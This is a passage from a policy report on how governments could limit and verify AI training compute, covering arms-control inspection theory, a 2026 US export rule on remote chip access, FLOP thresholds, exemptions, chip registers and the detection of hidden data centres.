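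A bank's records stop tracking money once a depositor withdraws it as cash. Likewise, a cloud provider's records stop tracking a model once the customer downloads it. They will show, perhaps years later, that someone used enough compute to train the model, but not where the file went.

### Inspections that reveal too much

If records are not enough, the enforcer has to look inside. The best-developed explanation of why people refuse inspections even when they are obeying the rules comes from arms control research.

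Coe and Vaynman ask why two rival states rarely agree to build fewer weapons, even though both would usually be better off if they did. They argue that a state can always prove its honesty by opening its territory to inspectors, so the common explanation, that each state fears the other will cheat, leaves open why states don't let inspectors in.

In their model, one state may secretly arm and another watches it. A deal holds only if cheating costs the first state at least as much as it gains:

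**δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k**

Here λ is the chance that an attempt to arm succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that the watching state detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded. S is what the two sides save by keeping the deal, which the watching state can offer as a reward for compliance. G is what the new weapons would be worth to the cheat compared with being caught and punished, k is the cost of the attempt, and δ is the discount applied to later outcomes.

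As an invented example, suppose S is 10, G is 30, k is 1 and the chance of success is one in five, ignoring the discount. Cheating then gains 0.2 × 30 − 1 = 5. The expected loss is 2 + 8τ, so the deal holds if the watching state detects at least 37.5 percent of attempts. If the weapons are worth 45 instead of 30, it has to detect 75 percent. Detection doesn't have to be perfect in either case, but the required rate rises with the value of the weapons.

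A state can often verify a limit well enough with its own spies and satellites. In the 1920s and 1930s, the great powers limited their battleships without inspections, because a battleship took years to build in an open yard. They could not do the same for military aircraft. A factory that made airliners could switch to bombers, so checking would have required inspectors on the ground. The British Admiralty opposed inspections because inspectors would have discovered how low its stocks of war material were.

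The theory centres on that objection. Inspectors thorough enough to catch cheating may also learn things that would help their government in a war. If one side needs more intrusive inspections to be reassured than the other can safely allow, no deal is possible, even if both want one.

Iraq is Coe and Vaynman's most striking case. It had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. The inspectors needed to see Saddam Hussein's palaces, which were large enough to hide weapons work, but he also lived there while the United States was trying to help his opponents overthrow him. The office that concealed the weapons programmes also ran his personal security. American officials took his refusals as evidence that he was hiding something. Recordings of his meetings with senior officials support the view that he was protecting himself. Coe and Vaynman's further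 claim, that the 2003 war would not have happened without the trade-off, is much harder to establish.

The trade-off can sometimes be solved. In the early 1980s, the United States proposed inspections of Soviet missile sites at any time and in any place, then realised that it could not accept the same inspections at its own sites. The two countries' 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles relied on narrower access. American negotiators had proposed monitoring a single production plant with a sensor that showed whether a missile leaving it was of a banned type, without revealing the design of permitted missiles.

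For compute, the risk that inspections will expose secrets depends on who owns the building and what else is in it. A commercial data centre in a country with a free press has relatively few military secrets to lose, while a cluster used by an intelligence agency has many. The UN Scientific Advisory Board warns that even such a cluster's location or capacity could reveal something sensitive. *Verification for International AI Governance* therefore recommends keeping AI infrastructure away from sensitive sites where possible. The theory applies less directly to domestic limits, because a government can order its own companies to admit inspectors. The companies will still worry about trade secrets and customers' data, with good reason if inspectors leave for jobs with competitors.

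### Telling permitted work from forbidden work

Political scientists who study dual-use technology, which has both military and civilian uses, break the inspection problem into two parts. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military use from civilian use, and integration is how widely armed forces and the economy use the technology. When the uses are hard to tell apart, inspectors need to look more closely, and the more integrated the technology is, the more secrets they will see when they do.

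Civilian and military uses of nuclear technology are hard to tell apart, since the same enrichment plant can make reactor fuel or bomb material. But the technology is confined to a few sites and purposes, so states have accepted close inspection without exposing the rest of their armed forces. Civilian and military uses of satellites were once easy to tell apart. By the 1980s, however, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also wreck it, and satellites had become essential to both armies and businesses. American and Soviet negotiators tried repeatedly to ban anti-satellite weapons and failed.

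By these criteria, AI belongs with the satellites, and some scholars expect that international limits on military AI will fail for the same reason. That may be too pessimistic about limits on compute. An H100 is easy to tell from an ordinary office processor, and an inspector inside a hall containing thousands of them is unlikely to mistake it for a warehouse. Verification is harder when a rule permits some uses of those chips and forbids others, so a limit on who may hold chips is easier to verify than a limit on what holders may do with them.

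Harack and colleagues draw nearly the same distinction. A state can use satellite images and intelligence to estimate how much another is investing in chips and power, but not to reliably determine what computations it runs. They judge that states could not verify rules on data-centre computations today, but probably could after five years of serious effort, which most governments have not begun. For this estimate, they deliberately made pessimistic assumptions, including that developers will be able to spread training across many small data centres with little loss of efficiency.

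Inspectors would have an easier job if developers trained models on different hardware from the kind they use to run them, in different buildings. At present the same chips do both. The United States and the Soviet Union faced a similar problem with long-range missiles. They failed to agree on a freeze in 1964, then reached a limit in the early 1970s without inspections. Coe and Vaynman credit better spy satellites. Another explanation is that the missiles became easier to distinguish from space rockets. In the early 1960s, Soviet nuclear missiles and space rockets shared boosters and launch pads, but by the end of the decade the missiles were going into underground silos and the space rockets were not. Both changes probably mattered.

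### Are AI chips the new uranium?

Many proposals for controlling chips borrow from the control of nuclear material. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear field, and several of them treat the chip supply as the equivalent of the uranium or plutonium in a bomb. O'Keefe's *Chips for Peace* plan is named after President Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace. Member countries would regulate advanced AI at home, share the benefits and restrict supplies to countries that stayed out.

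Critics object that AI chips differ from uranium, which has two main uses, making electricity and making bombs. An inspector can watch a power station without monitoring its customers, because they never touch the fuel. AI chips have many legitimate uses, and customers use the chips themselves. Closely supervising every chip would mean supervising much of what businesses and researchers do with computers, and would give whoever ran the system a great deal of power.

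The usual reply is that the supply of chips is even easier to control than the supply of nuclear material. TSMC makes about 90 percent of the most advanced AI chips, according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board. Koopmanschap and Barten say it also dominates the advanced packaging that joins the processor to its memory, and has no rival at a comparable scale or success rate. The memory comes from three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. With so few companies involved, governments could track every new chip to its destination or, in the worst case, halt production. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could build a secret factory for the most advanced chips today, because such plants are too large and complex.

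This argument establishes that governments could control where new chips go. The critics are worried about what happens afterwards, when an inspector has to separate a forbidden training run from thousands of lawful jobs, and having few suppliers doesn't help with that. The uranium comparison is therefore fairly good for limits on selling chips, but poor for limits on using them and weak for chips already sold. According to *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), authorities under an international agreement would very likely know of the large clusters, but violators might keep small data centres that nobody monitors.

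Two other differences support the critics. A bomb needs a rough minimum of material, set by physics, but the compute needed for a given AI capability falls as developers find better methods. Koopmanschap and Barten accept that if it falls far enough, secret chip factories would become feasible, although they expect small hidden data centres to defeat the inspectors first. The concentration of supply also creates a political problem. The dominant suppliers are in Taiwan, South Korea, the Netherlands and the United States, and a Chinese government might see a control system that relies on them as a way to keep China behind. Hatz recounts a similar case from 1946, the Baruch Plan, which would have put dangerous nuclear activities under an international body. According to one study in the review, the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it looked like an attempt to make American dominance permanent.

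Hatz still defends the use of nuclear history, arguing that it is useful to learn why a nuclear policy would fail for AI. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, is more optimistic and concludes that the foreseeable problems of verifying AI agreements could be reduced to a level that nuclear arms control has managed before. That would require researchers to develop affordable ways of checking hardware without exposing secrets, and governments to set up a partial inspection system with the legal powers to expand it quickly. A government that imposed a limit tonight would have neither, but governments could begin on both without announcing any limit, for instance by requiring chip sellers to record the serial number and first buyer of everything they ship.

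## Writing the rule: what it limits, when it starts and whom it exempts

A government that decides to limit compute needs a rule that chip sellers and data-centre managers can apply the next day. Its drafters must decide what the rule restricts, what unit it uses, the level above which it applies, when it starts and what exceptions it allows.

The remote-access rule that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released on 16 November 2026 is the most recent example of all five choices. It took effect three days later as an interim final rule, which binds before the public comments on it. According to BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the rule aims to stop companies from Macau and from countries under a US arms embargo, including China, from training advanced models on American chips in foreign data centres. The rule is much milder than a halt, because BIS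 can license anything the rule restricts. But it came into force almost as fast as a midnight order would, and lawyers who advise chip sellers soon found places where its provisions conflict.

### What the rule restricts

BIS wanted to restrict a service, the renting out of computing time, but its powers mainly concern goods, software and technology. It had advised in 2009, and again in 2014, that its regulations did not cover such services, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The drafters therefore restricted the supply of chips instead. A supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre if it knows the centre provides, or will provide, more than a set amount of computing to the covered companies.

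That wording alone would miss chips already in a data centre. BIS covers them by treating a change of use as a movement of goods. Suppose a data centre in Norway begins renting a large cluster to a Chinese company next spring. The chips stay in their racks, but under the rule the change is a "transfer (in-country)" that needs a licence. WilmerHale notes that whoever holds the chips must get the licence, even an operator that had no part in importing them. The firm also questions whether BIS has the authority for all of this, since the agency asked Congress for a law on remote access and Congress has not passed it. If a court shared those doubts, the control on installed chips would probably be easier to challenge than the control on new shipments.

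The rule applies to exports, so it also does not cover a Chinese company that rents chips in an American data centre, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). US officials can at least inspect those data centres and demand their records, but limiting the total compute available to Chinese companies would require regulating the rental service itself.

A government can also restrict a finished model instead of chips. In June 2026 a US order led Anthropic to suspend Fable 5, one of its Claude models. Such an order can work the same day, because a developer that hosts its own model can simply stop serving it, and nobody has to locate the chips. But the developer can still use its hardware for other work, including training the next model. Restricting access to a model therefore suits a danger in a particular system, while a limit on compute is meant to prevent such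 systems from being built.

### Counting to 12 million

The BIS threshold of 12 million TPP equals about 750 H100s. National Law Review calculates that 334 of Nvidia's newer B200 chips, or 223 of its B300s, would exceed it. Nvidia sells the B200 in racks of 72, so a data centre could rent out four racks to covered companies without a licence, but not five. The unenforced AI Diffusion Rule of 2025 set a higher threshold of 26.9 million TPP per customer per year, but it counted chips shipped, while the new rule counts computing provided.

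A cluster at the threshold is too small for satellites to find reliably, so the rule relies on paperwork. Before selling to a foreign data centre, a supplier must obtain the results of the centre's checks on its customers, including who owns them. If the centre refuses or is unable to provide this information, the law presumes that the supplier knows of a forbidden use until the supplier can resolve the doubt. This helps an enforcer without a register, because the party that has the information must produce it or lose its supply of chips, but it has little effect on a data centre that already has all the chips it wants.

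If the threshold applied to each building separately, operators could stay under it by spreading a customer's work over several buildings. BIS therefore adds up the computing at "linked data centers", which are sites that share resources and workloads as one system, even if their only connection is digital. Because the definition depends on how the sites work together, it does not clearly cover a customer that rents 500 H100s from each of three unrelated companies. Each company would be under the limit and might not know about the other rentals. Comparing customer lists, as Heim and Egan suggested, would help an enforcer find such a customer. A drafter could close the gap by applying the limit to the customer's total from all providers.

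It is also unclear whose computing counts towards the total. BIS's preamble refers to computing power for "an entity" in one place and for "companies" in another. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes the limit as applying to a single company, whereas National Law Review uses the plural. This may just be loose wording, but a data centre with 20 unrelated Chinese customers, each renting 100 H100s, would be far below the limit if it applies to each customer separately and more than twice over it if it applies to all of them combined.

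### Why a limit on capacity does not limit the run

A threshold in TPP limits how fast a customer can compute, but not for how long. Assume that chips achieve 40 percent of their peak speed, a little less than the half that the European Commission assumes. Then 750 H100s, just under the BIS threshold, perform about 2.3 × 10²⁴ operations in 90 days:

**750 × 989 × 10¹² × 0.4 × 7.8 million seconds ≈ 2.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP**

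In a year they would reach 9.4 × 10²⁴, just short of the limit in the midnight order. The BIS threshold does not prevent this and was not meant to. BIS wants to keep rented clusters too small for covered companies to compete with leading developers, who use far more chips.

A limit meant to stop dangerous training anywhere in the world has to be much tighter. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, proposes one for a coalition led by the United States and China. The agreement would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Smaller runs would be unrestricted. It would also prohibit anyone from keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. This is much stricter than registration, because the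 owner of a larger cluster could not keep it in an unmonitored building even after declaring it.

The table applies the same assumptions to clusters of different sizes.

| Cluster | FLOP in 90 days | FLOP in a year | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 H100s, the limit in Scher and colleagues' plan | 4.9 × 10²² | 2.0 × 10²³ | 5 years |
| 80 H100s | 2.5 × 10²³ | 1.0 × 10²⁴ | 1 year |
| 750 H100s, just under the BIS limit | 2.3 × 10²⁴ | 9.4 × 10²⁴ | 39 days |
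| 10,000 H100s | 3.1 × 10²⁵ | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | 3 days |

A drafter who starts with a limit on training can use this arithmetic in reverse to find the largest cluster that is safe to leave alone:

**number of chips = permitted FLOP ÷ (peak operations per second × share of peak achieved × longest likely run in seconds)**

Reaching a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP within a year would take 80 H100s, or 40 if developers train with 8-bit numbers, which roughly double the speed. The limit of 16 H100s therefore leaves some margin for better use of the chips, or for a violator who joins a few small clusters together. It gives much less protection at the lower threshold of 10²² FLOP, where approval becomes compulsory, because 16 H100s would pass that in about 18 days. The plan therefore still depends on small operators to report their own runs.

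Scher and colleagues say that nobody knows at what level of training compute danger begins. They chose a low limit, 10²⁴ FLOP, because they think setting it too high would be catastrophic. That is less than some existing models took to train. They estimate that DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10²⁴. People could keep using those models but could not train another on the same scale. Anyone who thinks the risk of extinction is remote will find this hard to justify, and the dispute is much more about that risk than about the arithmetic. The plan lets its governing council change the thresholds later. Any rule based on FLOP needs to be adjustable in this way because training methods improve.

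### Surprise or notice

The main argument for surprise is that holders can use a notice period to finish training runs and buy more chips. With six months' notice, a company with 10,000 H100s could perform 6 × 10²⁵ operations, six times the limit in the midnight order. Barnett (2026) warns in *The Closing Window* that governments could also build reserves of unmonitored chips if they expect a worldwide ban.

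American policy shows how hard it is to measure what happens in such a gap. After BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad had an opportunity to buy advanced chips. About a year later, the Commerce Department issued guidance that it would enforce licence requirements for those subsidiaries. NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* reported that it was unclear how many chips had been shipped in the meantime. This opportunity came from a lapse in enforcement, not an announced future ban, so it doesn't prove that notice causes stockpiling. But officials still had to work out afterwards who had bought what, as they would after a notice period.

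The argument for notice is that it gives lawful users time to adapt and reduces drafting mistakes. The November rule has several problems that a consultation would probably have caught. It exempts data centres that run only recommender systems, such as software that suggests products in an online shop, for covered companies. But according to Katten, the preamble lets operators serving such systems continue for 90 days and then requires a licence. The firm advises clients to confirm that the exemption is available before relying on it. Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) adds that the text does not specify what happens to a data centre that applies for a licence and is still waiting for an answer when the 90 days end.

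The rule also restricts the manufacture of advanced chips for designers that BIS has neither approved nor authorised. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) points out that designers with headquarters in some friendly countries, notably Israel, cannot qualify as authorised. Those without separate approval had almost no time to prepare and faced disruption as soon as the rule took effect.

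BIS is accepting comments on the rule until 19 January 2027, so it can correct mistakes, but only after companies have begun to bear the cost. It can also tell individual companies by letter that they need a licence for particular shipments, which lets it close a gap without rewriting the rule. Both tools are reasonable for an agency that has to act quickly, but the letters mean that a company reading the published rule may not know everything BIS requires of its competitors.

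A rule can take effect in stages. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* (2024) applied some controls from 2 December 2024 and others from 31 December. A sudden limit on compute could likewise stop purchases, sales and movements of chips at once, then limit their use a few weeks later. Holders would have little chance to stock up, while a hospital or a weather service would have time to show that its work is lawful. However, a forbidden training run could continue during those weeks. If the government fears a particular run, it should stop that run by name on the first day.

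### Claiming that the rule was always there

A 2023 regulation already requires a licence for chips exported "for" a company from one of the covered countries. BIS now maintains that this always included chips for a foreign data centre where such a company was the main remote user, with more than half of the total computing. It says companies that broke the 2023 rule on this reading should report themselves. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls the agency's claims about earlier arrangements significant but contestable, and they are hard to reconcile with the advice BIS gave in 2009 and 2014.

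Treating the limit as having existed since 2023 helps an enforcer, because nobody can complain about a lack of notice and investigators can pursue old contracts. But it may also discourage the people the government most needs to hear from. A data centre that rents 60 percent of its capacity to a Chinese company must apply for a licence to continue, and applying would give BIS evidence of a possible violation going back years. Katten recommends that companies consult a lawyer before disclosing anything. A government that imposes a limit without a register needs holders to come forward quickly, so it would do better to promise not to punish them for what they declare in the first weeks.

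### Building the register before it is needed

Barnett argues that governments should prepare long before they want to restrict anything, partly because some failures would be very hard to undo. If chips spread among thousands of small owners, they would be hard to collect. If a developer trains a dangerous model, it cannot prove to a rival government that it has deleted every copy. Training such a model might take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but running it might take only a few, so officials would have to watch much smaller clusters. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian organisation whose staff also wrote the proposal by Scher and colleagues, so the two papers share many assumptions.

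Barnett argues that nobody can tell in advance when the last good moment to act will be, because researchers cannot measure how many untracked chips are too many or predict before training what a model will be able to do. He concludes that governments should, without waiting for a clear signal, identify existing stocks of chips, require developers to report their hardware, and fund research into how to tell training from inference. He also wants new chips to report their location and stop working if they cannot. He would limit small buyers' direct purchases and steer them towards rented computing, so that the hardware stays in large sites.

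Barnett describes the costs as relatively small but does not estimate them. A register of large purchases would be cheap, since sellers already keep invoices, but steering small buyers away from owning chips would be a bigger burden. A university laboratory with its own machines would have to depend on a cloud company, and the dominant cloud companies would gain customers. The location requirement could also disable a lawful owner's chips if the system failed.

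Another objection is tactical. Creating a register warns holders that a limit may follow, which gives those who expect to break it a reason not to register. This weakens the register, but it would still be useful. A company that registers 5,000 chips for tax relief or a warranty in an ordinary year has little reason to lie, and it cannot easily withdraw the entry when an order arrives. Sellers' records would expose many of the holders who don't register. A government could then impose a limit by surprise and know immediately where to send inspectors, whereas without a register it would have to either warn holders or search without knowing where the chips are.

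### Exemptions for small quantities

Small users are numerous and mostly harmless, and supervising all of them would take more inspectors than any government has. Scher and colleagues therefore leave training below 10²² FLOP unrestricted. Anthropic made a similar choice when it adopted a voluntary six-week delay but let smaller research continue. A company can reasonably do this because it knows what its own researchers are working on. An outside enforcer sees only how much compute each job uses, so it may not be able to tell when several small jobs belong to one large project.

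The usual sign of abuse is that many orders or contracts fall just below the limit, especially if the customers share an address, a source of payment or an owner. A drafter can reduce the problem by applying the limit to the total that one ultimate owner buys or rents over a year. BIS did part of this when it counted linked sites together and considered where the parent company had its headquarters.

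Adding up small jobs will not help if the jobs are valuable in themselves. Experiments on a few chips can show a developer how to train a larger model with less compute. Scher and colleagues therefore propose restricting research as well as chips, with inspectors checking that medium-sized runs use only approved methods. They acknowledge that such restrictions are controversial and normally a bad idea. Leaving small research alone is probably worthwhile during a six-week delay, because it keeps staff at work, but over several years it could undo much of the limit.

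### Exemptions for a purpose

BIS exempts recommender systems because it does not think they pose the same threat to national security as other advanced AI. The exemption spares online shops and social media companies, which use large numbers of chips to rank products and posts. It could be abused, because the same chips can train a language model and the data centre may have to rely on the customer to say which is running.

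The drafters tried to keep the category small. The system must be "exclusively designed and exclusively used" to rank, filter or suggest commercial products, services or content, and software that generates new text, images or code does not qualify. The supplier must also tell BIS who the customer is, how much computing it gets and what checks the supplier made. Investigators can compare these reports with the customer's business, and should ask for an explanation if a shop's computing triples while its sales stay flat. Other businesses will ask for the same treatment, and the category could grow with each request. A legislature can slow this growth by giving every purpose exemption an end date, so that the businesses using it have to justify it again.

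Scher and colleagues likewise plan exemptions for narrow uses such as self-driving cars. An advantage of their proposal is that the exempt chips would sit in monitored facilities, where inspectors could check how they are used. With unmonitored chips, regulators would have to rely almost entirely on the operator's word.

### Exemptions for trusted holders

The November rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, countries that BIS considers likely routes for diversion. A recipient with its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States is exempt, presumably because US authorities can question and punish the parent company.

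Trusted holders can weaken a limit by acting for others, as Indians with bank accounts did for neighbours with cash to hide. An American company could import chips into Malaysia without a licence and then rent them to a Chinese developer. BIS anticipated this, and WilmerHale notes that the separate control on data centres has no exception for US-owned sites. The company therefore cannot knowingly use the chips to provide more than 12 million TPP to covered companies.

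In return for the exemption, the exporter must file a monthly report of every shipment, including the parties and their ultimate parents, the final destination, the product, its TPP and the quantity (National Law Review, 2026). An enforcer could use these reports to spot a small subsidiary that suddenly imports thousands of chips, or a company that changed owners just before placing an order. The United Arab Emirates has a tighter arrangement, which exempts shipments from licensing only if the recipient and all the users are on a list of approved organisations. Compiling a list takes longer than defining a category such as "American-owned", but officials can remove one organisation from a list without changing the rule for everyone else.

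### Grace periods and existing chips

A data centre that was providing more than the threshold to covered companies before publication has 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence to continue. The drafters probably allowed this time because an immediate cut-off would have broken contracts and might have stopped services that BIS would later have allowed.

In ninety days, a site renting out 10,000 H100s could perform 3.1 × 10²⁵ operations for its customers, three times the limit in the midnight order. BIS would already regard the arrangement as illegal if a single covered company used more than half the site, but it might not if the site divided the same capacity among several Chinese customers and many others. New chips for the site need a licence from the first day, so it cannot easily expand, but it can still use its existing chips as much as it likes.

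The penalty for missing the deadline is also vague. The preamble warns that data centres without a licence may "face future export restrictions". Such restrictions matter a great deal to a company that buys new chips every year, but much less to one that plans to close after a final training run.

Grace periods tend to grow, as India's exemptions did, from three days to five weeks. The signs are repeated extensions, a rise in power use before the deadline, and contracts dated just before the rule. A better clause would fix the end date in the text and limit each site to the computing it provided in the month before publication. It would also require the operator to apply within the first two weeks, so that officials had most of the period to decide. If the rule is meant to stop a dangerous training run, the grace period should cover only inference.

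Exempting chips that people already have gives them a grace period with no end. The Commerce Department's weekend guidance did this, since it did not require data centres to stop using their chips or cut off servicing, according to NTD. This avoided a fight over property and left nobody with useless machines. It also let buyers who had moved fastest before the guidance keep their advantage. That may be acceptable for a limit meant to slow the growth of a rival's computing power, but not for a halt, which has to stop the installed chips.

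### Individual licences

No drafter can foresee every legitimate use, so most rules let officials approve cases one at a time. The standard those officials apply can greatly change an applicant's chances. For example, in January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* replaced presumed refusal with case-by-case review for some chip sales to China, though the same chips still needed a licence.

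That rule at least attached conditions. The Federal Register (2026) text caps a seller's total shipments of a product to China and Macau at half of what it ships to customers for use in the United States. The recipient must also screen its customers to prevent unauthorised remote access. The cap protects American buyers from shortages, but it is a weak limit on China's computing power because the permitted quantity rises with American sales. A company that sells a million chips at home may send 500,000 to China.

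The November rule also provides for case-by-case review for data centres, but Legal 500 notes that it does not list the factors BIS will consider. Officials could refuse or approve nearly every application without amending the rule. Outsiders can judge which is happening only if BIS publishes how many licences it grants and how much computing they cover. A drafter who wants the threshold to be an effective limit should therefore cap the total TPP that officials may license each year and require them to publish the running total.

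## Finding existing chips and keeping new ones from being diverted

Officials can enforce a limit on compute only on chips they know about. On the first morning of the midnight order they have no register of chips, so they must build one while holders are deciding whether to cooperate. Factories also keep making chips, and officials have to keep the new ones from reaching buyers who would never register them.

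### Freeze, declare, compare

The government should start with a freeze. When it imposes the limit, it would also ban anyone from selling, exporting or moving AI chips without permission, and tell customs officers, freight companies and warehouses to hold any chips in their care. Otherwise an owner could empty a building the day before inspectors arrive. A freeze also sets the date to which every later count refers, much as India's central bank asked banks what they had held at the close of business on the day of the announcement. After that date, an unexplained move is an offence whatever the owner intended. A freeze misses chips moved before it takes effect, and it does not stop anyone from using chips where they are.

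Everyone who holds more than a few chips would then have perhaps ten days to declare their models, serial numbers and addresses. The government should ask the owner of the chips, the owner of the building and the main customer separately, since these are often different companies. Malaysia's trade ministry says that Speedmatrix, a Malaysian company on a US trade blacklist, is a tenant in other companies' data centres (*Megaspeed*, The New Indian Express). When three companies describe the same servers, a false declaration goes unnoticed only if all three give the same false information, but declarations still miss anyone who doesn't report.

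Officials can then compare the declarations with sales records, though some chips may remain untraced. Epoch AI identified the owners of 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips in its count, but the sites of only 15 percent. It attributes 1.12 million of the remaining chips to China and the rest to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work would find owners for many of these chips, leaving about a million with no known owner, which they treat as a rough upper bound on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

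Sales records are weakest after the first sale. In November 2026 the Taiwanese server maker Gigabyte used serial numbers to trace servers reportedly found in Shanghai to a Malaysian customer that had bought them a year earlier, according to *Taiwan's Gigabyte traces AI servers reportedly found in China to Malaysian customer* in The Straits Times. Gigabyte said it did not know how the servers had got to Shanghai. To find out, an investigator would have to question the Malaysian customer and then each later holder in turn.

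Customs figures can help investigators decide where to look for diverted chips. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Epoch calls the gap consistent with smuggling. Differences in how countries classify goods and record where a shipment began can also cause such gaps, so they justify an investigation but are weak evidence against any one company.

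### Why small sites are the hardest to find

Electricity bills and photographs from above can reveal undeclared data centres. Most commercial buildings use much less power at night, but a data centre draws nearly the same amount around the clock. So do cold stores, telephone exchanges, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines. US officials have counted 137 such mines, with a combined capacity of over 10,000 megawatts. Officials can therefore use large, steady loads to list buildings that need a closer look.

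Cooling equipment is the best visible sign that a building is a data centre. The table gives Koopmanschap and Barten's description of sites of three sizes. It also shows how long each site would take to reach the midnight order's limit if its chips ran at 40 percent of their peak speed.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling equipment visible from outside | Data centres worldwide above this size | Time to reach 10²⁵ FLOP |
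|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, odd on a building of about 2,000 square metres | 335 to 1,325 | 29 days |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers, as on hospitals and supermarkets | Between 1,325 and 30,000 | 10 months |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units on a 12-metre container | 10,000 to 30,000 | 8 years |

The claim that satellites are reliable above 10 megawatts comes from a test of one automatic image classifier. It found every data centre above that size and missed all four smaller ones, which drew between 0.5 and 3.2 megawatts. Four sites are a very small sample, and Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that intelligence agencies may be able to find data centres below 10 megawatts.

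How hard it is to find hidden chips depends as much on how many innocent sites look similar as on how faint the signs are. Suppose a country has 50 hidden sites of 1,000 chips each among 20,000 other buildings with similar cooling and power use. A screening method that catches 80 percent of the hidden sites and wrongly flags 2 percent of the other buildings would produce 40 real finds and about 400 false alarms. Inspectors could work through that list in a few months. If the 50 sites held only 100 chips each, perhaps two million ordinary electricity customers would look similar, and the same method would produce about 40,000 false alarms for the same 40 finds.

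The search for hidden chips fails before the enforcer's other jobs do. Whenever developers learn to train with less compute or the government lowers its limit, smaller sites begin to matter. Supervising declared chips then takes more work because there are more sites, but inspectors still know where each one is. Control of new chips still starts at the same few factories. Undeclared chips become harder to find because smaller sites give fewer signs and more buildings resemble them.

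All of this assumes that nobody is trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten say that officials cannot rule out a deliberately hidden site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though one at the upper end would be difficult to hide. A site that generates its own electricity does not appear in the utility's records, so officials should also ask who is buying large generators and fuel. Vibration and noise sensors can help confirm a suspicion about one building, even an underground one, but they have to be close to it, so officials cannot use them to search a whole country. Monitoring internet traffic is unlikely to help much, because the heavy traffic in a training run passes between chips inside the building.

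### Inspections and rewards

Inspectors have to verify that declared chips exist and are where the holder says they are. Gregory C. Allen's written testimony to the US House science committee cites a 2024 investigation by *The Information*, which reported that smugglers who learned of an inspection copied the serial numbers of servers they had already sent to China and attached them to other servers. Inspectors should therefore come unannounced, read each chip's identity electronically instead of trusting a label, and visit an owner's other sites on the same day so that the owner cannot show the same chips twice.

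Inspectors can check a random sample instead of every chip. If an owner has declared 10,000 chips and secretly moved a tenth of them, an inspector who asks to see 30 chips chosen at random by serial number has a 96 percent chance of finding at least one missing. If only 1 percent are gone, that chance falls to about a quarter, and the inspector needs to sample about 300 chips for a 95 percent chance. Sampling is therefore good at exposing large removals, but it is much less likely to catch an owner who removes a few chips a month, and it doesn't help at undeclared sites.

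The best source of information about an undeclared site may be someone who works there. At the $30,000 per chip assumed earlier, a reward of 10 percent of the value of the chips found would be $3 million for a cluster of 1,000 H100s. The government could fund the reward by selling the chips to a lawful user. But small sites employ few people, who may be partners in the scheme. Rewards also attract false tips, so the government should pay only after inspectors have found the hardware.

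Holders sometimes reveal their chips by trying to sell them or borrow against them. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, found 132 listings for export-controlled chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. The sellers' claimed stock implied about 100,000 H100s, although CNAS calls the data patchy and probably unreliable. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, used Chinese government records to identify at least 56 restricted chips that universities and research institutes had bought as part of larger contracts. According to The Business Times' *Nvidia Blackwell chips turn up at China site tied to Alice Huang*, loan documents led reporters to a rack of 72 Nvidia chips in Shanghai that a company had offered as collateral. A government with legal access to loan registers and insurance policies could search them in the first week.

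### What a hidden one percent could do

Suppose all these steps work very well and only 1 percent of the world's stock stays hidden. That would be 202,000 chips. If each performs like an H100 at 40 percent of peak speed, and the owners somehow combine them for 90 days, the total is:

**202,000 × 989 × 10¹² × 0.4 × 7.8 million seconds ≈ 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP**

This is about 60 times the limit in the midnight order. Treating each chip as one H100 is a simplification, but probably a reasonable one. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) equates 660,000 H100-equivalents with roughly 3 percent of the world's compute, which implies a world total of about 22 million.

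The owners are very unlikely to combine their chips. A single site with that many chips would draw about 200 megawatts, far above the minimum that satellites can detect. Spreading the work over many small sites would avoid this, but the sites would have to exchange large amounts of data over links much slower than those inside a data centre. The owners would probably have different chips and aims, and each would have to trust all the others not to collect the reward.

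A violator could break the order with only a fraction of the hidden chips. About 3,250 H100s can reach 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days, so the hidden 1 percent could supply 62 violators. Each site would draw a little over 3 megawatts, about as much as the largest data centre that the satellite classifier missed. Enforcers should worry more about how many missing chips one owner controls than about the total number missing.

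### Tracking new chips from the factory

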